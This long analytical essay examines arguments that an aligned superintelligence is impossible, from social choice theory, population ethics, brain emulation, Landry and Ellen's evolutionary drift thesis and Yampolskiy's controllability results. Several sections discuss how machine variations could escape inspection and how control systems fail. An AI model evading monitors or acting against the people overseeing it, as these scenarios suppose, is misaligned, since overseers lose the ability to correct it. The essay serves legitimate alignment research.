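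Developers already combine conflicting judgements when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this method turns the ratings into a single collective preference and obscures how it settles the conflicts. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from impossibility theorems that the method cannot align an AI with everyone, and recommends aligning each system with a specific group of users. That will help if the group's members want similar things, but even a small group can produce a cycle, as the three people in the flood wall example did.

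### One ordering of populations

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) uses results from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, rather than Arrow's theorem. These results show that any single ordering of outcomes violates at least one condition that most people find plausible, even if it reflects only one person's values.

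One such theorem grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Measure how well a life goes by a number, where anything above 0 is worth living, and compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | Population |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, and another 999 million at 1 |
| R | The same billion people as in Q, all at 2 |

Four conditions each look reasonable:

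1. Q is better than P, because everyone in P gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. R is better than Q, because R is perfectly equal and total welfare is higher (2 billion instead of 1.1 billion).
3. R is not better than P, because a vast number of lives barely worth living does not outweigh a million excellent ones. Parfit called the opposite view the Repugnant Conclusion.
4. If R is better than Q and Q is better than P, then R is better than P.

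Conditions 1, 2 and 4 together contradict condition 3. An AI that maximised total welfare would break condition 3 by preferring R to P. One that maximised average welfare would break condition 1 by preferring P to Q, because the average is 100 in P and 1.1 in Q.

Choosing a convenient set of voters doesn't help here, because the argument has no voters. An AI that never has to choose between such different populations will never act on the comparison it gets wrong, which is probably enough for a medical assistant. A superintelligence that influenced how many people would ever live could not rely on avoiding such choices.

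But no human being can satisfy all four conditions either. If alignment meant satisfying them all, the theorem would prove that nothing could be aligned, including a perfectly obedient machine. Alignment in the ordinary sense doesn't require satisfying all four, because people who understand the conflict can decide which condition to give up. That decision may be very hard, but the theorem shows that they have to make it or leave some comparisons open.

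### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley recommends leaving them open. He argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense, which ranks every outcome against every other. One of the two alternatives he considers is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. An AI could rank R above Q and leave P unranked against both. This ranking would not fully satisfy condition 1, but it would not contradict the condition by placing P above Q.

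The other alternative is to spread probability over several complete orderings. Suppose an AI gives a probability of one third to each of these, from best to worst:

- R, Q, P, which breaks condition 3
- P, R, Q, which breaks condition 1
- Q, P, R, which breaks condition 2

An AI can be two-thirds confident in each of the first three conditions, but it cannot be more confident than that in all three at once. Every ordering breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be a third or more. For a cycle of n such conditions, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. Eckersley uses bounds of this kind to turn impossibility theorems into what he calls uncertainty theorems.

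The proposal is incomplete, because the AI still has to act. These three orderings have the same pattern as Ann's, Bo's and Cal's rankings. If the AI goes by whichever comparison is more probable, it prefers Q to P, R to Q and P to R, which is a cycle again. If it scores each outcome under each ordering and maximises the expected score, it again has one complete ordering, and the original theorem applies. Uncertainty helps if it makes the AI do something else in doubtful cases, such as asking people or avoiding irreversible steps. Eckersley conjectures, but does not prove, that uncertainty about objectives is connected with the risk of severe unintended consequences.

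*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for using training methods that make people always choose between two answers, with no way to say that the answers cannot be compared. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. It argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. This is a good objection to giving an AI a single number to maximise, but a weaker objection to alignment, because a partial order can represent such values.

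### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) combines the problem of conflicting values with two other problems. Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where somebody defines it, and that solving it would not make society safe.

To support the claim about definition, Großmann points out that people can easily reconstruct intentions after the event. If an AI had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers would have called it aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, a critic who judged by results could call the same AI misaligned. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, but argues that human values are too varied and changeable to provide a single target. AI systems may also alter the values people judge them by, for instance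 by making people more willing to let machines decide.

The argument that alignment is unsolvable rests partly on the hardness results for verification and partly on scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. However, Großmann concedes that "narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions", and denies only that anyone can give reliable guarantees for open-ended use. The argument therefore does not rule out a working construction unless every superintelligence must have an open-ended target, which the paper does not prove.

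The third claim is that aligned systems can combine into harmful collectives. Suppose 10,000 residents each ask an assistant to write a detailed objection to a building plan, and the planning office can read 50 a day. Every assistant does what its user intends, but the office needs 200 working days to read the objections. Großmann also cites experiments by Shen and colleagues on models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Organisations of several such models achieved business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments on collectives first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

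This claim assumes that the individual systems are aligned, so it is important for policy but does not show that alignment is impossible. The assistants served their users well but the town badly, so whether the blocked office counts as a failure of alignment depends on whose interests they were meant to serve. Großmann replies that aligning the whole group of assistants only moves the problem up a level, because groups interact with institutions and with other groups.

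### Principles from a fair process

People who disagree about values may still agree on how to settle the disagreement. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should be aligned with principles produced by a fair process. They reject two common alternatives, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several parties and too little weight to justifying the AI's behaviour to everyone it affects.

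One candidate for such a process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Gabriel had earlier proposed for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that people behind the veil choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so they cannot favour themselves. If Ann, Bo and Cal did not know who would own the house by the river, they might rank the walls more similarly.

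Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct system of values, but answers that it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process". That is correct, but moving the problem can make it easier. Losing parties often accept election results they dislike. A process also doesn't have to produce the complete ranking that Arrow required. The three residents could draw lots between the walls, which would give each of them an equal chance of getting their favourite and give the AI a definite instruction.

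Disputes about what is fair can continue indefinitely, and somebody has to run the process with real people. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that when language models simulate the people affected by an ethically contested question, they fall short of standards for deliberation and representation. An AI that consulted only its own simulation of the public would not have followed a fair process.

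### Instructing a superintelligence

Even people who agreed on everything might not know what to ask for. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics, that a superintelligence would have options that people could not have imagined and that do not fit human concepts well. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans aligned with ants and writes seven short memoirs for them.

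In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop medicine, which no ant could have requested, and the colonies die when a disease comes. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants' nests. In others, the humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants, but their actions are restricted. In one of these, they may only give the ants information, which the ants can't understand. In another, they may only take actions that an ant would recognise, which excludes making an antifungal. In the last scenario, a council debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants on voyages near the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics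 would no longer be an ant.

Vinding (2018) had made a similar point in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, arguing that we can infer almost nothing from the preferences of our ancestors of ten million years ago about whether they would have wanted to colonise space.

Conitzer assumes that people can technically achieve each kind of alignment, and asks whether they would be satisfied with it. The argument is therefore much more about how much good an aligned superintelligence could do than about whether one can exist. The humans who may take only recognisable actions still serve the ants, though less well than they could. Conitzer allows that some of the scenarios may be acceptable and that people might settle for them. A machine that cured every disease its users named would be superintelligent by any ordinary standard, even if it never pursued possibilities they could not understand.

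The analogy is also weakest on the most important point, because people, unlike ants, can ask for an explanation and refuse permission until they get one. Conitzer considers that people might, with effort and help, usefully weigh in on a superintelligence's decisions, but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. Conitzer thinks a really good solution may require answers to the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that an AI could discover for itself, but denies that the problem is hopeless.

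### Targets that remain

A commenter on the LessWrong post *why the ai alignment problem might be unsolvable* distinguishes aligning a superintelligence with a single person or a fairly coherent group from making it agree with all of humanity on every moral question. The commenter calls the second goal "certainly impossible" and says this is not news.

Arrow's theorem does not affect an AI that follows one person's instructions, because that person is, by design, a dictator in Arrow's sense. One person's values can also conflict. Someone who compares three flats on price, size and location, and prefers whichever flat wins on two of the three, can end up in the same cycle as the town. But an instruction such as "rent the one nearest the station" settles the choice without a complete ranking of flats. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would count as aligned under this target. The serious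 objection to the target is Gabriel and Keeling's, that other people may have to live with the results.

Nearly everyone wants to avoid catastrophe. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to deny that humanity has coherent preferences, yet still names humanity's survival as a common objective. If everybody ranks extinction below every other option, Arrow's weak Pareto condition requires the group ranking to put it last. Majority rule also puts it last if more than half of the people do, because extinction then loses every vote against another option and can't be part of a cycle. People can still disagree when a choice involves risk. Two people who both dread extinction may differ over whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of it in exchange for a cure for cancer, but they could still agree to forbid anything riskier than the stricter of them would allow.

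Großmann replies that this target assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society can combine and grow in ways that are difficult to foresee. This does make the specification hard to write, but the problem is one of forecasting and would remain even if everyone had the same values.

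## Human minds as an existence proof, and the long-run objection

The most direct argument that an aligned superintelligence is possible starts from people. It has five steps:

1. Some people are intelligent and wish others well.
2. A person's mind depends on the matter in their brain, so matter can form a mind of this kind.
3. A computer could run a faithful emulation of such a brain, which would think and care as the person does.
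4. If the emulation ran thousands of times faster than the brain, it would be superintelligent.
5. It would still wish others well.

If every step is right, the non-existence claim is false. Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and they already show that a mind can have both general intelligence and goodwill. An argument for non-existence must therefore depend on a property that people lack, such as superhuman ability or silicon hardware.

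### Forum versions of the argument

In the 2023 forum thread about a prize for an impossibility proof, one commenter proposed simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. The thread's author answered that greater power brings new temptations, so a simulation that behaved well at that speed might fail at 20,000 or 30,000 times. Another commenter argued from ordinary people instead, since anyone who wants a machine that shares their aims is already an arrangement of matter that does. This commenter could not imagine how a machine could be able to work out what that person should do while no machine could act on the answer.

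A third version of the argument involves copying everybody. It assumes that for every person there could be a machine so similar that no detector, even one using 10^35 computing operations, could tell the two apart by their behaviour over about a year. If these machines replaced people one at a time, starting with heads of government, no replacement could change how the world turned out, because a detector could use that change to identify the machine. The machines would therefore govern exactly as people would. To improve on present governments, the machines would instead copy the best possible team of up to 10 billion people.

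But undetectable differences can add up. Suppose each replacement changes the probability of some disaster by at most one in a million, which is too little for the detector to register. Eight billion replacements could then change it by any amount. To keep the total change below 1%, each replacement would have to change the probability by less than one in 800 billion. A year-long test also wouldn't reveal machines that slowly drift away from the people they copied.

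The most abstract version of the argument starts with a table that lists a response to every possible input. Such a table is a program, so one of the possible tables is supposedly an aligned superintelligence. A commenter correctly objected that being able to write a table as a circuit doesn't make it a superintelligence. Some tables are harmless and some may be extremely capable, but the argument assumes, without showing, that at least one is both.

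### From a kind person to a superintelligence

There is little evidence about whether kindness would survive a huge increase in power. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre pointed out that parents are aligned with their children and work hard to keep them safe without being under their control. Parents have enormous power over small children, so goodwill can survive a large gap in ability. But evolution gave parents a special attachment to their own children, and relatives and neighbours can step in when it fails. An emulation with power over everyone would have neither safeguard. Many people abuse power, which is good reason to expect that many emulations would too, but the existence argument requires only one that wouldn't.

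Another difficulty is that an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed would have 10,000 years of experience in one calendar year, and nobody knows what that would do to a person's character. Its operators could limit the risk by running it for a week of its own time, which would take about a minute, then passing its notes to a fresh copy of the original and repeating the process. Each copy would have to stay kind for only a week, although the notes might gradually mislead later copies.

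Speed alone gives a narrower kind of superintelligence. A day at 10,000 times normal speed is 27 years of thought, most of a mathematician's career. But the extra speed would not make laboratory experiments run faster or help with ideas the original person could never have grasped. Copies trained in different fields would add breadth, and a few thousand of them working together would plausibly be far more able than people in almost every field. They would still be far below the limits set by physics, so the argument cannot show that an AI at those limits could be aligned.

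Some critics in the thread denied that a simulated person would prove anything, because brains are made of constantly reacting organic molecules and computers are made of hard, stable parts. This difference matters from hour to hour only if the emulation leaves out something that affects behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so whoever builds one must choose enough detail to capture what affects behaviour. Someone could also define AI to exclude copies of people. Anyone trying to prove that aligned AI cannot exist would then have to explain why people designing a mind could never achieve what people copying one could.

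An emulation would also weaken the unknowability claim. People might have known the original person for decades before anyone switched on the copy, which would give them much better evidence than they have about most software. However, that evidence would come from a life lived at human speed and with human power.

Nobody can make such a copy yet. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that in March 2026 Eon Systems announced it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated body. The brain model dates from 2024 and predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. If a copy of a person had errors on that scale, it might not share the person's character. By September 2026 Google had mapped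 the whole brain and central nervous system of an adult male fly, which has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons put human proofreading alone at $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that the whole map could be completed in about five years for $100 million, and predicts the first human emulation within decades, though not within a few years. Its author took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but has become less certain that emulation will help, because AI is developing so fast.

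### A textbook from a hundred years ahead

Yudkowsky accepts that aligned superintelligence is possible and doubts only that people will build it in time. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but wrote that none of it was "about anything being impossible in principle". He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared these missing ideas to the ReLU, a simple unit used in neural networks. Researchers used a more complicated and fragile unit, the sigmoid, for decades before they discovered how well the ReLU worked.

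Researchers usually find such ideas by trying things and failing. According to Yudkowsky, they can't do this with a sufficiently powerful AI, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. They also have limited time, because he expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. He set a low standard for success and would have accepted an AGI that completed one very useful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He predicts that people will build a lethal system before an aligned one. This is a weaker claim than saying an aligned system can't be built, because it allows that people might succeed with another century and unlimited attempts.

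Kaarel Hänni thinks the textbook is a confused idea. In *alignment is infinite*, Hänni distinguishes a big problem, making things go well through every future gain in intelligence, from small problems, such as safely creating one system smarter than humanity. The small problems have solutions, and one example is humanity next year, which will be slightly smarter than humanity now. Hänni also thinks that some kind of mind upload would probably be safe to create in the right setting.

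Hänni argues that the big problem never ends, because new ways of thinking keep appearing and people can rarely understand one well before it is in use. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have foreseen the internet, let alone worked out how to manage it. Mathematicians took two thousand years after Euclid to learn some of the most important facts about axioms. A fixed method for handling every such change would be like a fixed method for doing all future mathematics. Besides saying that a proof of safety would be endless, Hänni claims that people could not handle the changes even remotely well without continuing to think about them.

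These examples show convincingly that a finished set of instructions would be incomplete, but they leave open whether some rules could last. Mathematics is endless too, but Pythagoras' theorem never needs revision, and a rule such as "make no irreversible change without permission" might remain useful even if people had to keep working out how to apply it. An AI could also do this continuing work itself, and would then be aligned without anyone having written the complete textbook. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim that no aligned AI can exist.

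Hänni and Yudkowsky disagree less than their remarks about textbooks suggest, because the single task that would have satisfied Yudkowsky is a small problem in Hänni's sense. Hänni thinks there probably exists a text containing the source code of a mind, somewhat smarter than people, that would destroy any AGI anyone built, do nothing else for a century, and then destroy itself. An AI that guarded humanity and stayed ahead of it indefinitely would be far harder to make, and Hänni suspects doing so will never be a good idea.

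### Machinery that maintains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's ideas to AI safety researchers, go further. They argue that even an AGI that started out aligned would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Will Petillo reconstructed their argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. In a slightly different arrangement, it goes like this:

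1. The AGI is self-sufficient machinery. It keeps learning, repairs itself and makes its own replacement parts without help from people.
2. Making and running these parts requires different conditions from those that people need.
3. The parts keep changing as the machinery learns new code, replaces hardware and connects components in new ways. Some changes have effects that nobody foresaw, including the AGI.
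4. Changes that help the changed parts to last, spread or multiply become more common.
5. Any control system can detect and correct only some of these effects, and preventing the drift would take more control than any system can have.
6. The machinery therefore gradually alters its surroundings to suit its own parts, whatever its original goals were.
7. People cannot survive in the resulting conditions.

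This argument does not require the AGI to want anything harmful. Remmelt Ellen's *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats and become infected. The parasite has no plan, but forms that happened to change rats' behaviour this way left more descendants. Variations in an AGI's code or hardware could likewise spread because of effects that no part of the AGI intended.

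The first premise limits the argument to AI that can form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, holds that no such system can be compatible with biological life, even in principle. The argument does not cover a superintelligence that relied on people to make its chips. *Limits to Control*, a summary of the research programme, gives the theory's minimal definition of safety, which is keeping conditions within the range that people need to survive. An AI that failed this test would fail almost any definition of alignment.

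Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen says it would be so much faster than biological evolution because machines can reuse functions that already exist, copy code almost instantly and produce new hardware in days to months. These are good reasons to expect faster change, but they don't imply any specific timescale, including 500 years.

Premises 2, 3 and 7 are empirical. Premise 3 is very plausible for any large machine that learns. Premise 2 is true of manufacturing, since chipmakers use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But they do so inside sealed equipment, in factories where people work, so it doesn't follow that these conditions must spread across the whole planet.

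Ellen adds that hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can. This makes coexistence easier if that range includes the conditions people live in, as it does for today's computers. A greater worry is that machines don't need the planet to stay habitable. Petillo notes that people who ruin their environment endanger themselves, whereas a self-sufficient AGI could poison the air and keep running. To establish premise 7, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the lack of this need leads to lethal conditions even if the AGI started with a strong preference against such conditions.

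### Selection against control

Petillo and Ellen both regard premise 5 as the crux. Petillo illustrates it with two physical systems. The atoms of a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so physicists can predict the gas's pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow until long-range predictions are useless. If an AGI's effects on the world resemble the orbits more than the gas, no model will be good enough to predict them.

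However, control doesn't always depend on long-range prediction. Space agencies steer probes among several moons by measuring and correcting their course along the way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) agrees with Landry and Ellen that no system has enough possible responses to counter everything its environment might do. It concludes that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component all the time. An AGI would have to control only the effects that threatened people, and it might manage that even if it missed countless others.

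A simple model shows how much control would be enough. Suppose one part in a billion has a variation that makes it multiply 1% faster than the rest in each generation. If nothing stops them, these parts make up half the population after about 2,100 generations, or 174 years if a generation lasts a month. Suppose instead that inspectors find and remove 2% of them in every generation and miss the other 98%. The ratio of these parts to the rest is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, each generation, so their share declines. Even if one part in a billion acquired the variation in every generation, the share would settle at about one in ten million.

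Ellen answers that inspection favours variations that escape it. If inspectors can't detect a variation, its removal rate is zero and it spreads as before. This is a serious point, and bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are a familiar example. But a variation that changed the chemistry of the whole atmosphere would become easier to detect as it spread. The argument works only if the harm stays hidden, or if nobody can reverse it by the time it becomes visible.

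### Copies, votes and checksums

One critic of Ellen's post suggested that a superintelligence could keep many copies of itself that compared their entire software with one another and switched off any copy that differed. It could also use checksums, short codes calculated from a file that almost certainly change if the file does. The critic argued that no corruption would then become established before the end of the universe.

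In the Future of Life Institute interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), the researcher Anders Sandberg makes the more general point that engineers can use redundancy to build a much more reliable process from unreliable ones, provided the error rate is below a certain level. For example, if three components each fail independently with probability p and a majority vote decides, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.1, this is 2.8%, and a further vote among three such groups lowers it to 0.23%. With p = 0.6, voting makes the system less reliable than a single component, because the majority is usually wrong. Sandberg says something like this jump in reliability might happen with AI.

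Ellen replies that correcting a flipped bit is simple because the original value is known, while errors at higher levels are ambiguous. A checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed, but a learning system is supposed to change, and a checksum can't show whether it has learned something dangerous. Voting among copies doesn't help if they have all learned the same mistake. The AGI could keep its goals and its checker fixed while it learned everything else, as in some proofs about self-modifying programs, but Ellen would still object that the fixed part couldn't predict all the physical effects of the rest.

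Redundancy works better against inherited changes. Natural selection requires offspring that resemble their parents, but a factory can build every replacement from a stored master design. If a circuit board acquired a useful fault, the fault would disappear when the board wore out. To keep premise 4, Landry and Ellen must point to changes that persist outside the design, such as learned code or the arrangement of factories and supply lines. An AGI could restore these from a master copy too, but it would lose some of what it had learned.

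Other readers replied that engineers already operate very complicated systems with few failures. A defender of the argument cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company had strengthened its controls after two earlier disasters. The example shows that checks can miss something important. But most aircraft still land safely, and the example doesn't show that errors must accumulate until a system fails completely.

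### Systems that limit themselves

Some designs avoid premise 1. The critic of Ellen's post proposed that a superintelligence could move onto a biological substrate, so that its needs would be closer to people's. Ellen replied that it would then no longer be artificial, and that the argument would still apply if its parts were standardised like hardware. The first half of this reply implies that the argument doesn't rule out every superintelligent mind. A simpler design would leave chipmaking to people. Competition might push companies to automate that too, but this wouldn't make the design impossible in principle.

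People who control the supply of parts can also change the direction of selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of compliant and self-directed AIs and lets people restrict how they are copied. Even if people can perfectly tell the two kinds apart, the compliant ones outgrow the others only when human independence from AI exceeds a threshold. Reliable AI may make independence seem a waste of effort, and people could then lose the abilities they need to enforce the restriction. The model supports the worry about selection, but the result depends on conditions people can influence.

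Another proposal is to put most of the machinery on planets where nobody lives. A reader of *The Control Problem*, Ellen's longer account, similarly objected that machines could use the rest of the solar system, so turning the Earth into a foundry is plausible but not logically necessary. Ellen answered that this assumes the machines decide whether to expand, whereas selection works without a decision. That is a fair reply if nothing restrains the machines' spread, since those that reached the Earth would have more room to multiply. If a control system could reliably keep them away, the proposal would work, so the dispute is again about premise 5.

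An aligned AGI that understood the argument might also shut itself down before it became dangerous. One reader compared it to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon and kills himself to protect his neighbours. Defenders of the argument objected that the AGI's goals might change before it acted. But the argument describes a gradual drift over as much as 500 years, so the AGI would have plenty of time to act while it was still aligned. A shutdown timer fitted by the builders would be safer still, because it would not depend on the AGI's willingness to stop.

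Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that human minds show general intelligence is possible, but that there is no evidence any mind or state can fully unify itself, and all known ones contain internal conflict. This is a reason to distrust any plan that relies on one AGI keeping all its parts under control. But people with conflicting desires keep promises for decades, so a system may not need complete unity to keep one important commitment.

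### What a proof would need

Petillo aimed only to show that the argument is plausible, and left out the proof of premise 5. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, Ellen answered that readers had to understand the argument's structure and premises before its formal version could persuade them. Others made stronger claims. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for lay readers, calls any form of external alignment strictly impossible in the long term.

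In the thread about the prize, Landry offered a more formal argument based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work. Landry argued that most programs have no simpler equivalent, so an AGI inside the world generally cannot predict the world faster than events unfold, and therefore cannot prevent the drift. But Chaitin's results are about the length of programs, not how long they take to run, and a short program may run for centuries. Even if prediction were impossible, it would not follow that the AGI cannot prevent the drift, because a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather.

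A valid proof would have to show that the risk cannot be made small enough. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an impossibility proof might show that an AI cannot keep its cumulative probability of failure low through many rounds of self-modification. Let pₙ be the probability that the system becomes irreversibly unsafe in century n, given that it was safe until then. The probability that it stays safe for N centuries is

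(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

If the risk is 1% in every century, the probability of staying safe for 10,000 years is 37%, and it approaches zero as time goes on. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each century, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the system runs. Failure is certain in the end only if the risks for each century add up to infinity, or if failure is certain in some particular century. Landry and Ellen would therefore need to prove that no self-sufficient design can reduce its risk fast enough to keep that sum finite. The limits on sensing and modelling that they cite show that some errors will always occur, but not that the probability of a fatal one must stay high enough to make the sum infinite.

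The proof would also have to specify a time period. One reader pointed out that an argument allowing infinite time may prove very little, because nearly anything possible eventually happens. For example, the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable whether or not anyone builds an AGI. A theorem about the next 500 years would matter far more, but proving it would require measured rates of variation, inheritance and detection for machinery that nobody has built.

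HΩ hosted a *Limits to Control Workshop* in Louisville, Kentucky, in June 2025 to try to formalise the limits on controlling AI. HΩ's reading list included two papers still marked as forthcoming, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart.

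## Who must prove what, and what a proof would change

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. He also criticizes AI safety researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution when nobody has proved it, and argues that they bear the burden of proof.

He uses "control" to mean that people stay safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

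| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout |

### The order to disobey

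To rule out explicit control, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying would require the AI to disobey, so it violates the order either way.

This argument proves that nothing can obey every possible order. That is as true of a soldier or a ten-line program as of a superintelligence, so the proof doesn't use the capability condition. It supports the non-existence claim only if alignment means literal obedience to every order. Yampolskiy considers that kind of control undesirable, partly because orders can be paradoxical. Under aligned control, a car could instead ask the passenger what she meant.

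Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is mainly a case against coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that these wishes would belong to a different humanity, which might even come to prefer extinction. That is a reasonable objection to this one proposal. He then claims that any superior adviser must have different values from ours, because it would otherwise be of little use. This doesn't follow, because an adviser that shares our values can still be useful for its abilities, just as a pilot who shares her passengers' wish to land safely in Rome is useful because she can fly.

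The paper contains no separate proof against implicit or aligned control. Yampolskiy describes them as compromises between the two extremes that trade control for safety and guarantee neither. Most people would want one of these two kinds of control, so the missing proof is the largest gap in the argument. He does show that people can be treated well without being in control, as babies are by their parents, and he thinks people looked after by a superintelligence would likewise have to give up their freedom. That is a reason not to want such an AI, but it has no bearing on whether one could exist.

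### Theorems from other fields

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from about a dozen fields and argues that a solution to the control problem would contradict them. The method is sound if controlling an AI requires something that a theorem rules out, but he doesn't show this for most of the results.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | No general test | Whether one chosen design is aligned |
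| Löb's theorem | Unknowability, if an AI has to certify its own successors | Whether people can certify them in a stronger theory |
| Unpredictability of a superintelligence | Unknowability, if people have to predict every action | Whether they can predict that no action will be harmful |
| Limits on regulators | Non-existence, if control has to be perfect | Whether imperfect control is enough |
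| Conflicts between values or standards of fairness | Non-existence, if an AI has to satisfy all of them | Whether people can choose which to give up |
| The cost of computing every consequence of an action | Unbuildability, if good conduct requires that calculation | Whether an approximation is good enough |
| The small share of AI researchers who work on safety | None of the four | Whether a careful developer could succeed |

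The argument for unpredictability is that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But a driver who can't predict which turns a navigation app will choose can still be confident that the route ends at the address she entered.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby observed that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because if it kept the error at exactly zero, it would have no information to act on. A simple cruise control, for example, opens the throttle on a hill only after the car has begun to slow down, but drivers are content with a nearly constant speed. With a superintelligence, even a small error might be fatal, but that needs a separate argument, because Ashby's result does not imply that the errors are large.

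For medical tests, the fairness theorem means that if two groups have different rates of illness, no useful test that misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones can have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive results across the groups. Suppose a test catches 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in two groups of 100. If 50 people in the first group are ill, the test flags 40 of them and 10 healthy people, so 80% of its positive results are right. If 20 people in the second group are ill, it flags 16 of them and 16 healthy people, so only half of its positive results are right. A hospital has to decide whether equal error rates or equally reliable results matter more, and an AI that carried out that decision would be acting as intended.

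Yampolskiy concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't stop designers who can choose their program, but he expects that in practice they will face an arbitrary one. A leading machine-learning conference may attract over 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, so he estimates a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build an early AGI. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance rises to about 9%. This is a forecast about who will build AGI first, and it could be right even if aligned AGI were easy to build.

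*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy, is more cautious. It sorts the theorems into five groups by what causes the impossibility: the limits of deduction, as in Turing's and Gödel's theorems; different inner workings that can produce the same observations; limited experience that fits many theories; conflicting goals; and calculations that take too long. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously and only "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that no safe design exists, and a much better supported one.

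### The theorist's burden and the builder's

Yampolskiy's paper quotes an answer Yudkowsky had given years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design", including human beings, some of whom are nice.

Yudkowsky also distinguished two senses of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had always used the word in the second sense, which explains how he could call friendly AI impossible and keep working on it. Yampolskiy sets out to establish impossibility in the first sense, but most of his evidence supports only the second, because it shows that many approaches have flaws and that nobody has found one that works.

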